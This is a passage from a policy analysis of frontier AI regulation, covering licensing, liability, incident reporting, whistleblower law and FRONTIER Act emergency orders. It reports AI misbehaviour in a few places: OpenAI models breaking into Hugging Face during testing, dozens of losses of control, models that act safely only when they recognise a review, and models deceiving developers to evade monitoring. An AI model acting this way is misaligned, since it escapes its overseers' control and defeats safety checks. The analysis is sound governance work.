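Developers do not need immunity to accept outside checks, and granting it would be a large concession for something a legislature can simply require. SB 315 already requires audits without granting immunity, and OpenAI has since endorsed mandatory third-party reviews at the federal level, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

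### Whether fear of lawsuits makes companies write less

The best argument for giving safety records some legal protection is that a company's honest records can be used against it in court. An engineer who writes a memo saying that a filter is too weak might persuade managers to fix it. If they don't, the memo may become the most important evidence for victims' families who sue the company.

Suppose there is a 5% chance of a virus attack that kills 200 people and leads to a $2 billion claim against a company. A better filter costing $40 million would halve that chance, preventing $50 million of expected harm, so a careful company would install it. But this company doesn't yet know how weak its current filter is, and it can either test that filter or avoid finding out.

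| What the company does | Chance of attack | Families' chance of winning | Expected damages | Cost of filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not test | 5% | 40% | $40 million | None | $40 million |
| Tests, records the danger and does nothing | 5% | 80% | $80 million | None | $80 million |
| Tests and installs the better filter | 2.5% | 20% | $10 million | $40 million | $50 million |

With these odds of winning, which are invented for illustration, the company's cheapest choice is not to test, though society would be better off with the new filter. If the law requires the test, installing the filter becomes the cheapest choice, because a written record of the danger makes doing nothing more expensive.

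Now suppose the legislature encourages testing by making the results privileged, so that the families cannot use them in court. Doing nothing after a bad test then costs the company $40 million instead of $80 million, so it no longer has a financial reason to install the filter. In this example, a duty to test works better than a privilege. But the duty works only if the law specifies what to test, and the state frontier AI laws mostly leave that to the developer's own framework.

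Cybersecurity provides some direct evidence that companies write less when plaintiffs might obtain the documents. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed people who respond to data breaches. Courts had ordered some companies to give plaintiffs their investigators' reports. Lawyers responded by telling investigators to leave out recommendations, or to write no report at all, which made it harder for companies to learn from the breach. AI developers could similarly have lawyers run their risk assessments and keep the frankest conclusions out of writing.

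The evidence from medicine is mixed. American states protect hospitals' internal reviews of their doctors from use in lawsuits, and since 2005 a federal law has also protected reports that hospitals send to patient safety organisations. Susan Scheutzow (1999), in *State Medical Peer Review*, compared states and found no sign that stronger protection led hospitals to report more disciplinary action against doctors. The University of Michigan's health system told patients about its mistakes and offered to pay when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims there then fell by 36% and lawsuits by 65%. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not explain the whole drop. Patients who receive an apology and an offer are also in a very different position from 200 families whose relatives were killed in an attack.

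Aviation gives more support for protecting those who report mistakes, though mainly individuals. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend pilots' licences, generally does not use the reports to punish them. The FAA started the programme in 1975 but handed it to NASA so that pilots would trust it. This suggests that engineers at AI companies would report more if they did not fear for their jobs. Whistleblower rules can address that fear without protecting the company from liability to victims.

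Courts have been reluctant to create a general privilege for companies' safety reviews. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of a ship's safety committee. The federal appeals court that covers California ordered the company to produce them, reasoning that companies have plenty of reasons to review their own safety even without a privilege. AI developers have such reasons too. They need to test their filters to improve them, keep customers and buy insurance.

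A narrower protection could draw on the law of air accidents. Federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash out of lawsuits for damages, but plaintiffs can still use the facts its investigators gather. A similar rule for AI could protect the opinions in an incident review but leave test scores, warnings and users' conversations available to victims. The rule should cover only reviews written after an incident. If it also covered what engineers wrote before a release, a company could ignore a clear warning and then keep that warning from the jury.

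## Licensing and approval before release

Under disclosure and liability rules, a company can release a model even if its engineers warn that a filter is too weak, and face the consequences later. A licensing law would require the company to get an authority's approval first. No American statute requires this of frontier developers. Senators have proposed partial versions since 2024, and in November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress for a similar requirement.

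### How a licence would work

A government can license a company, approve a product, or do both. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, cite the FAA, which issues one certificate for the design of an aircraft and another that lets a manufacturer build copies. For AI, a company licence would depend on how well the developer protects its model weights, how it contains models during tests, and who can stop a training run. Model approval would depend on what the model can do and how well its safeguards work.

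A company licence takes less work than model approval, because officials can renew it every few years instead of examining every release. It also applies before a model exists. But a well-run company can still build a dangerous model, and in the virus case only model approval would have tested the filter.

Suppose Congress required both. The company would apply for its licence before starting a training run of more than 10^26 operations. Officials would inspect its security and its plans for containing the model. Because there would be no model to test yet, they would also have to rely on the company's predictions of what the model could do.

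When training ends in March, the company files a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a stated use. The file includes the virus tests, every known way past the filter and a plan for monitoring users. Officials, or private testers with a government licence, repeat the most important tests and spend several weeks attacking the filter. The company also gives them a version of the model without the filter, so they can see what an attacker would gain by getting past it.

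Regulators then have to apply a standard, and existing agencies use very different ones. The FAA requires any failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which its guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks. An AI law could copy the FDA's test, or it could set fixed conditions, such as requiring any model able to help someone make a virus to have a filter that withstands 1,000 hours of expert attack. Fixed conditions are easier to apply but miss dangers that nobody has listed.

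The law also needs a deadline for deciding on a license, say 60 days, and a rule for what happens if officials miss it. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an overworked office will let dangerous models through, but if it counts as refusal, officials can block a model by doing nothing.

In the virus case, officials could approve the model for release in May, refuse it, or approve it on the condition that only vetted laboratories can ask it about viruses. The company could appeal within the agency and then in court. American courts usually uphold an agency's technical judgement if the agency has explained it reasonably, so building a better filter would probably be quicker than suing.

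If somebody finds a way past an approved model's filter, the authority can suspend the approval until the company fixes the problem. Suspending approval works for a model that runs on the company's own computers, but nobody can recall published weights. Developers also update their models often, so the law has to specify which changes need a new approval.

### Proposals in Congress

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave three reasons for governments to regulate frontier models before and after release. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed. Developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once many people are using a model. Models can also spread quickly, which lets people get around the safeguards. The paper proposed safety standards, reporting duties and some way to enforce the standards. One option, which it did not insist on, was to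 require a licence to release frontier models and potentially to develop them. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law.

Licensing had some support in the industry at the time. The paper's 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. Two years later, he told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous".

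The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill from Mitt Romney and four other U.S. senators, would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce to review models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks before deployment. Publishing a model's weights counted as deployment. But the bill covered only models "accessible to users in the United States", so a developer could have argued that a model it used only internally was exempt. The senators introduced it in December 2024, two weeks before that Congress ended, and it did not advance.

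Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to start a compulsory testing programme, and developers that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. PolicySoup's *S. 2938 (119th) Bill Overview* notes that officials could ask for a model's code, weights and training data.

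The bill is weaker than a licence because developers would have to take part in the programme before deploying a model, but the model would not have to pass. In the virus case, the company could apparently release the model even if the department's testers thought its filter was too weak. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) also says that the bill gives the department no formal power of oversight and no new money. It still considers the programme a form of regulation in practice, because developers would have to hand over information or pay a penalty, and it expects active regulation to follow. The department would also send Congress recommendations for federal oversight every year.

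Senator Mark Warner's bills concentrate on giving the government early access. The first, from July 2026, would make developers register frontier models and give the National Security Agency (NSA) the weights at least 21 days before release. Companies that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for every day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. The bill defines a frontier model by its abilities, not its training compute, and covers any model that performs well, or could after modification, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health (U.S. Senate, 2026). That definition would not go out of date as training methods improve, but a company would have to test its model to know whether the law applied.

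Warner's second bill, in September, would have given the government access 45 days before release. Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent on the 29th, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it by objecting (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). In the virus case, 45 days would fit between the end of training in March and the release in May. Officials would learn about the weak filter in time to warn the company, but access alone would not let them block the release.

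### Voluntary testing

The Trump administration chose voluntary testing. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a system through which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days. The final order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). Agencies would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the system covers.

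In September, the heads of AI companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It encourages developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies but, like the executive order, it is voluntary.

Voluntary testing can start quickly, without a new statute, and companies may share more with officials who cannot punish them. But companies can refuse, and those with the most to hide are the most likely to do so. Even a company that takes part can release its model after the government finds a serious problem.

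Yet the government has other ways to stop a model. Ten days after the order, Anthropic shut off access to two models it had just released because the administration had put export controls on them, according to Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt. Anthropic had no published criteria to meet, and officials had no deadline for a decision. A developer in that position bears many of the burdens of licensing without its protections, so a formal licence could suit some companies better than the present arrangement.

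### Amodei's plan and the waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five parts for frontier AI legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside AI companies, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of frontier development. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

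*Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a proposal that would require companies to assess the risk whenever they start training a new model or using one internally. A federal agency or a licensed private body would test the models and stage mock cyberattacks to see whether anyone could steal the weights. The government could then block a model that passed certain levels of ability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

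That power would cover training runs as well as releases. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an investor's newsletter, calls the combination "something close to a license to train". Amodei had earlier considered limiting the computing power companies use to make models more capable. He now prefers to set levels of ability, because a company can then move faster by making its models safer. He also wants a defined administrative process, which would address the problem Anthropic had in June.

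A rule can require developers to wait for an agency's approval, or it can let them release a model unless the agency blocks it. An understaffed agency would delay models under the first arrangement and let them through under the second, which also leaves the burden of proof with the government. The descriptions of Amodei's plan mostly mention a power to block, which is closer to the second arrangement.

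Unlike a licence, the speed limit would let a company sell a much more capable model as soon as it was trained. The company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the model to help build the next one. Amodei worries that each model will help to build its successor faster than people can check the results. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

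Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the waiting period in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The forecast is very uncertain, but this explanation is hard to dispute. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the forecast, the 60-day wait provides about a third of one year.

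Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. Even if it took six more generations of models to reach a critical level of ability, the waits would add only 84 days in total. Lotz (2026) reports Amodei's defence in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, he argues, so even six weeks is a "very substantial" delay for one of them. That is a good argument for a law that binds every company at once.

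In a similar essay that OpenAI published the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that companies should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before going past each successive level of AI ability. But as Parekh points out, they named no government role or means of enforcement.

| Proposal | What the developer would do | What officials could do about an unsafe model |
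|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Take part in Energy Department tests before deployment | Report to Congress; no pass mark |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Give access for up to 30 days before release, if it chooses | Advise the company |
| Warner's first bill, July 2026 | Register the model and give the NSA its weights 21 days before release | Warn the company; fine it only for failing to comply |
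| Warner's second bill, September 2026 | Give the government access 45 days before release | Warn the company |
| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Assess risks, accept outside testing, and wait 60 to 90 days before using the model to build the next | Block the release or the training run |

### The argument for approval first

Of the three kinds of rule, only licensing can block a model's release because the model is dangerous. The threat of a fine or a lawsuit may make a company more careful, but if it doesn't, the 200 people in the virus case die before any court is involved. Licensing also doesn't depend on how much the company can pay, or on anyone surviving to sue. It applies before the weights are public, while someone can still control them.

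Licensing also changes who loses when the evidence is unclear. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI had no definitive way to measure the model's autonomy. That uncertainty protected OpenAI under SB 53, because the state would have had to prove a breach. If OpenAI had needed a licence, it would have counted against the company and given it a strong reason to develop a better test.

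Placing the burden on developers is easiest to justify when a mistake would be permanent. If officials wrongly hold back a safe model, the company can release it later, and people miss its benefits in the meantime. If they wrongly approve a model that starts a pandemic, they cannot undo the harm. But delay can also do permanent harm, for example to patients who die waiting for a cure that the model would have helped to find. The best evidence on this trade-off comes from medicine.

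### What happened in other licensed industries

#### Medicines

In 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law at the time, the drug would have gone on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly sent the application back for lack of safety data. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Only 17 of the known cases were in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors. In 1962, Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

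Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half after the American drug law of 1962, and concluded that the law had done consumers more harm than good. The productivity of drug research also fell in Britain, though by less, so the American law cannot explain the whole decline.

A later change shows the harm of delay more clearly. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most 56,000 years were lost to drugs that the FDA approved under the new system and later withdrew. By these estimates, speeding up reviews did more good than harm, at least when the agency had extra staff. The FDA now aims to finish a standard review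 in about ten months.

Even careful reviews miss many dangers. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third later needed a new safety warning or were withdrawn, with only three withdrawals. Most of these dangers emerged gradually, as more patients took the drugs. Regulators might get no such gradual warning about an AI model that could help cause a pandemic.

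#### Aircraft

Flying has become much safer under licensing. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated that the worldwide risk of death fell from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968 to 1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018 to 2022, making it about 39 times lower. Better engines, training and accident investigations all contributed, and nobody can say how much of the gain is due to certification. Certification of a new type of aircraft by the FAA usually takes five to nine years.

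The Boeing 737 MAX shows how approval can fail. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work and approved the aircraft in 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after a flight-control system pushed their noses down, killing 346 people. Regulators had not fully understood that system. The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months after the second crash. Amodei's plan and the FRONTIER Act would both let licensed private bodies do part of the checking, which could fail in the same way if those bodies depended on the developers.

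#### Reactors

No member of the American public is known to have died from radiation released by an accident at a commercial nuclear plant. But NuScale, a company with a new design for a small reactor, spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on its application. It applied at the end of 2016, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finished certifying the design in January 2023.

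Delay at the NRC can also lead to deaths, because power companies that do not build reactors often burn coal or gas. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide between 1971 and 2009. A regulator that looks only at reactor accidents does not count such deaths. An AI authority could make the same mistake if its statute required it to consider a model's dangers and ignore its benefits.

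The comparison with these industries supports licensing more strongly where the regulator has a good test. A clinical trial measures what a drug does to people, and engineers know how often aircraft parts fail. Aircraft and reactors also change slowly enough for a review that takes years. If the developer in the virus case had to wait as long as a drug company, it would release its model in January instead of May. The model would be obsolete after a wait as long as an aircraft maker's.

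### Whether officials could recognise a dangerous model

There is no agreed test for separating safe frontier models from dangerous ones. For this reason, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a proposal from OpenAI that specified the preemption of state law in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors the system would depend on. A licensing law could also leave these underspecified.

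An imperfect test can still be worth using. Suppose companies submit 100 models, of which five are dangerous. The test catches four of the five but also fails 19 of the 95 safe ones. Officials hold back these 23 models, which costs $2 billion in lost benefits per model, or $46 billion in total. If each dangerous model has a 2% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, stopping four of them prevents $80 billion of expected harm, but if the chance is 1%, it prevents only $40 billion, which is less than the cost. Licensing breaks even when the chance is about 1.2%.

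Disagreements about licensing are often about that percentage. The test's false alarm rate also matters, and the authority could learn it from experience. It would learn much less about any dangerous model it let through, at least until something went wrong. Models that recognise when they are being tested could make this worse by behaving well only during the review.

Finding expert staff is another problem. The 2024 Senate bill would have let its new office hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules on appointments and pay, and would have directed other agencies to lend it staff. The NRC employs well over 2,000 people. An AI authority could be much smaller because it would supervise only a few companies, but it would compete with those companies for the same researchers. Fees like those in the drug industry could fund higher salaries, though an agency that depends on fees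 may become reluctant to annoy the companies that pay them.

### Incumbents and regulatory capture

A licence can protect the companies that already have one. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out, which critics call a form of regulatory capture. After Amodei published his plan, President Trump's adviser David Sacks called it regulatory capture, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) also describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

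The objection is serious if a licence costs as much as NuScale's application and small companies need one. It is less convincing for a rule that covers only frontier companies, because a company that spends billions on training can afford a safety case. Parekh notes that Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. But a start-up that caught up would still have to go through the process for the first time, while its rivals already knew the officials and had helped to write the tests. Amodei's motives matter less than the design of the law, because a company can profit from a rule that also makes people safer.

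Capture can also mean that an agency becomes too friendly with the companies it oversees, as critics said of the FAA and Boeing. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators with bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Such evaluators would see far more than an outsider reading a summary, but over time they might come to share the company's view of its risks. Moving evaluators between companies and publishing the reasons for each approval would help. Amodei supports letting states go further than federal law, which would also help.

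Liability is another check on a captured agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and endorses Amodei's argument that complying with regulation should not protect a company from lawsuits. Under that rule, the families in the virus case could still sue a developer whose filter officials had approved, so the developer would have a reason to fix weaknesses the officials had missed.

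### Open weights and internal use

Approval before release is most useful, and most restrictive, for models with open weights. The authority would have to consider what people might do after removing every safeguard, and few highly capable models would pass. As under the strict liability bill, researchers and small companies could lose access to the best open models. An American licensing requirement also cannot bind a company in China that does no business in the United States, and Americans would soon have copies of its weights.

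A licence that applies only at release comes too late for some dangers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, and one of them was unreleased. A thief could also steal a model's weights before its release. The bills with requirements timed to a release date would not have addressed either problem. The 2024 bill and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill also focus on deployment.

Moving the trigger earlier is difficult because the authority cannot test a model before it exists, and testing it afterwards is risky, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. A company licence helps most here, because officials can check before training starts whether the sandbox is secure, whether someone is watching the logs, and whether the weights are well protected. They can then require approval of the model itself before the company uses it widely. Amodei's plan comes closest to this, because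 it covers training and internal use.

### Constitutional limits

Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that stop people from speaking until an official agrees, but it is unsettled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption software. A Ninth Circuit panel held in 1999 that the rules were an unlawful prior restraint on source code, which programmers use to exchange ideas. It did not extend this holding to code that only a machine can read. The court later withdrew the opinion, so it is not binding precedent. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights.

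If a court did treat a model as speech, the licensing procedure would become very important. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing law and held that such a law needs a quick decision, prompt review by a court, and a censor who has to go to court and prove the case. A 60-day deadline and a fast appeal would help an AI licence meet the first two conditions. The third would weaken licensing more, because it would move the burden of proof from the developer back to the government, and placing that burden on the developer is one of the main reasons for having a licence.

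Mark and Scher nevertheless expect courts to let the government require approval of models. They are more doubtful about making AI research secret, which the government could defend only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A licensing rule for training is therefore more likely to survive in court if it leaves researchers free to publish what they learn. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the most dangerous AI development, so their optimism about approval deserves some caution.

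They see administrative law as the larger obstacle. The Supreme Court requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance, so a president could not safely base a licensing system on older statutes. Even with a new statute, agencies write rules slowly. The Government Accountability Office (2009) examined 16 federal rules and found they took about four years on average to complete. Congress could avoid much of that delay by writing the first tests and deadlines into the statute and letting the agency update them through a faster process.

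The statute should also say when a developer is entitled to approval. If officials must approve any model that meets published criteria, a company they refuse can show a court that its model met them. The company may have no grounds for appeal if officials can refuse for any reason.

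## Acting on a danger when no rule has been broken

A licensing authority can hold back a model simply because it is dangerous. Without a licence requirement, officials usually have to wait until the developer breaks a rule. In the virus case, the developer can release a model with a weak filter without breaking any rule. Conversely, a company that files an incident report a day late has broken the law even if the delay endangered nobody.

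With most safety rules, anyone who creates the danger also breaks the rule, because legislators understood the danger first. They knew that speeding kills people before they set speed limits. Nobody yet knows enough to write equally good rules for frontier AI, and developers set most of their own. A model can also become more dangerous overnight without any change by its developer, because someone outside the company has found a new way past a filter. Even when a developer may have broken a rule, proving it can be difficult, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed.

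Requiring a violation before officials can act protects companies. They can find out in advance what the law demands, and officials cannot shut down a company just because they dislike it. A law that lets officials act on danger alone needs some other protection against arbitrary treatment.

### Reporting events that hurt nobody

Officials cannot act on a danger they have not heard about. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would make developers report four kinds of critical safety incident:

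- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such deception, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, developers must report stolen weights or loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. Deception is the only kind of incident they must report when nobody has been hurt.

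The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results. An AI system's malfunction counts only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. One death is enough, whereas the American definitions of catastrophic risk start at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

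| Event | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act bill | EU AI Act's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | Report | Report only if serious harm follows |
| A model escapes from a test and breaks into another company, without injuring anyone | Probably no report | Probably a report | Report only if the damage is serious |
| A model hides its actions from its developer in ordinary use | Report if catastrophic risk is materially greater | The same | Report only if serious harm follows |
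| Testers find that a model's virus filter is weak | No report | No report | No report |

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced the bill the week OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face became public. Rep. Erin Houchin called the attack "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to a press release from Rep. Trahan's office.

But the bill does not define loss of control. The term could mean only a model that nobody can shut down, which may never have happened, or it could include an agent that opens a file it was told to leave alone. There were more than 80 losses of control in OpenAI's testing alone, so the broad reading could lead to hundreds of reports a year across the industry. Reading the term too broadly would still be better than reading it too narrowly, because officials can sort through trivial reports but cannot learn from incidents they never hear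 about.

The reports could be as short as California's, unless the Under Secretary of Commerce required more by regulation. The bill gives the Under Secretary no subpoena power to investigate further. After an incident at a very large developer, the Under Secretary could order a new assessment by the developer's independent verification organisation (IVO).

None of these definitions covers the weak filter in the last row of the table, because nothing has happened yet. A different House bill, proposed on 25 June 2026, would help by making developers report dangerous capabilities to the Secretary of Commerce, as well as security breaches and safety incidents (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*). In the virus case, the company would apparently have had to report its testers' findings before the release in May.

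### Employees who see the danger first

If the company says nothing, the testers may be the only people who can warn the government. Whether the law protects them can depend on their job, whom they tell, and whether they are reporting a danger or a breach.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting its activities, or retaliate against them for doing so, if they have reasonable cause to believe that those activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. They do not have to believe that the company has broken a rule. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal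 reporting channel and tell the employee who made the report each month what they are doing about it.

The testers in the virus case would qualify for protection under SB 53. An engineer on the payments team who overheard them probably would not, because assessing such risks is not part of the engineer's job. California's general whistleblower law covers that engineer, but for public dangers it mostly protects reports of suspected violations, and no violation is suspected here. SB 53 also leaves out contractors, who do a lot of the industry's testing.

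Older laws in Illinois and New York protect more people. SB 315 preserves existing rights in Illinois, where the Whistleblower Act covers an employee who believes in good faith that the employer's conduct poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. New York's labour law has a similar rule that also covers former employees and many contractors. In both states, the payments engineer could report the filter to the government without identifying a breach.

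Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The protection also covers reports of conduct that complies with the Act but defeats its purpose, so it might help an employee whose company has broken no rule. An employee who sees a danger that the Act does not address has less protection.

Congress has not passed a comparable law for AI companies. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. That last category would cover the weak filter. The bill would let workers take a complaint to the Department of Labor and, if the department did not decide in time, to a federal court.

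The FRONTIER Act has no such protection. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no "avenue" to report a violation. That is slightly too harsh, because the bill would create a confidential channel for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident. But the bill would not stop a company from firing an employee who used the channel, and the channel would not cover a weak filter, which is not a critical safety incident.

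#### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

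The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

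The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company has to be able to stop employees from sharing secrets, and a real breach of confidentiality can look like whistleblowing from outside. But the case shows an important gap in SB 53. The law is meant to protect safety researchers, yet its list of protected disclosures would not cover telling METR about a danger, even a real one, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI. A legislature could fix this by adding disclosures to evaluators who already have a confidentiality agreement with the developer.

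If researchers showed that a protected warning had contributed to their dismissal, SB 53 would require the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons.

SB 53 does much less to ensure that somebody acts on a warning. If the testers in the virus case told California's attorney general about the filter, the attorney general could not use SB 53 to stop the release. The state would have to rely on an older law such as public nuisance, as it has in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

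### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model because it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", without having to show that the developer had broken any law. The power would cover development and internal use as well as release, so an order could have stopped the tests in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, if the Secretary had found the risk catastrophic. In reality, the fifteen attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI could only ask it to stop similar tests.

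An order can apply only to particular users, purposes or means of access, or last only while a safeguard is missing, so it does not have to switch off the whole model. In the virus case, the Secretary could let the company release its model in May but limit questions about dangerous viruses to vetted laboratories until the filter improved. If the company could remove the danger by fixing something, the order would have to describe the fix.

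The Secretary can issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem and to respond, unless the Secretary explains in writing that the danger is too urgent. A final order requires a full written finding, with the facts and main reasons behind it. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them.

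| Day | What happens if each side uses all its time |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order on the company |
| 10 | The company asks for a hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary decides the case after the hearing |
| 45 | A final order replaces the provisional order, which would otherwise lapse |
| 135 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the company the information behind it. This puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas a licensing law puts it on the company. The deadlines also favour the company. If the Secretary hasn't finished by day 45, the provisional order lapses, and the Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts. The Secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.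 The Secretary must lift an order once the danger has passed, and must answer a company's request to lift one within 14 days.

Courts have a smaller role. No court can review or suspend a provisional order before a final order is issued, unless the company argues that the law itself is unconstitutional. Once a final order is issued, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

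Anyone bound by an order who violates it faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. OpenAI earns that much in about an hour and three-quarters, so the fine alone would not deter the largest developers. The criminal penalty probably would, because a person who wilfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years.

An order would also normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the company could not avoid it by releasing a slightly different copy. But the order could not bind people who had already downloaded open weights and were acting independently of the company.

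The bill's process for issuing orders is better than its process for discovering when one is necessary. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only very large developers have to hire an IVO. For other frontier developers, the Secretary relies on incident reports, tips or chance to learn of a danger. Even after a referral, the Secretary does not have to issue an order.

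### Other proposals to stop a model

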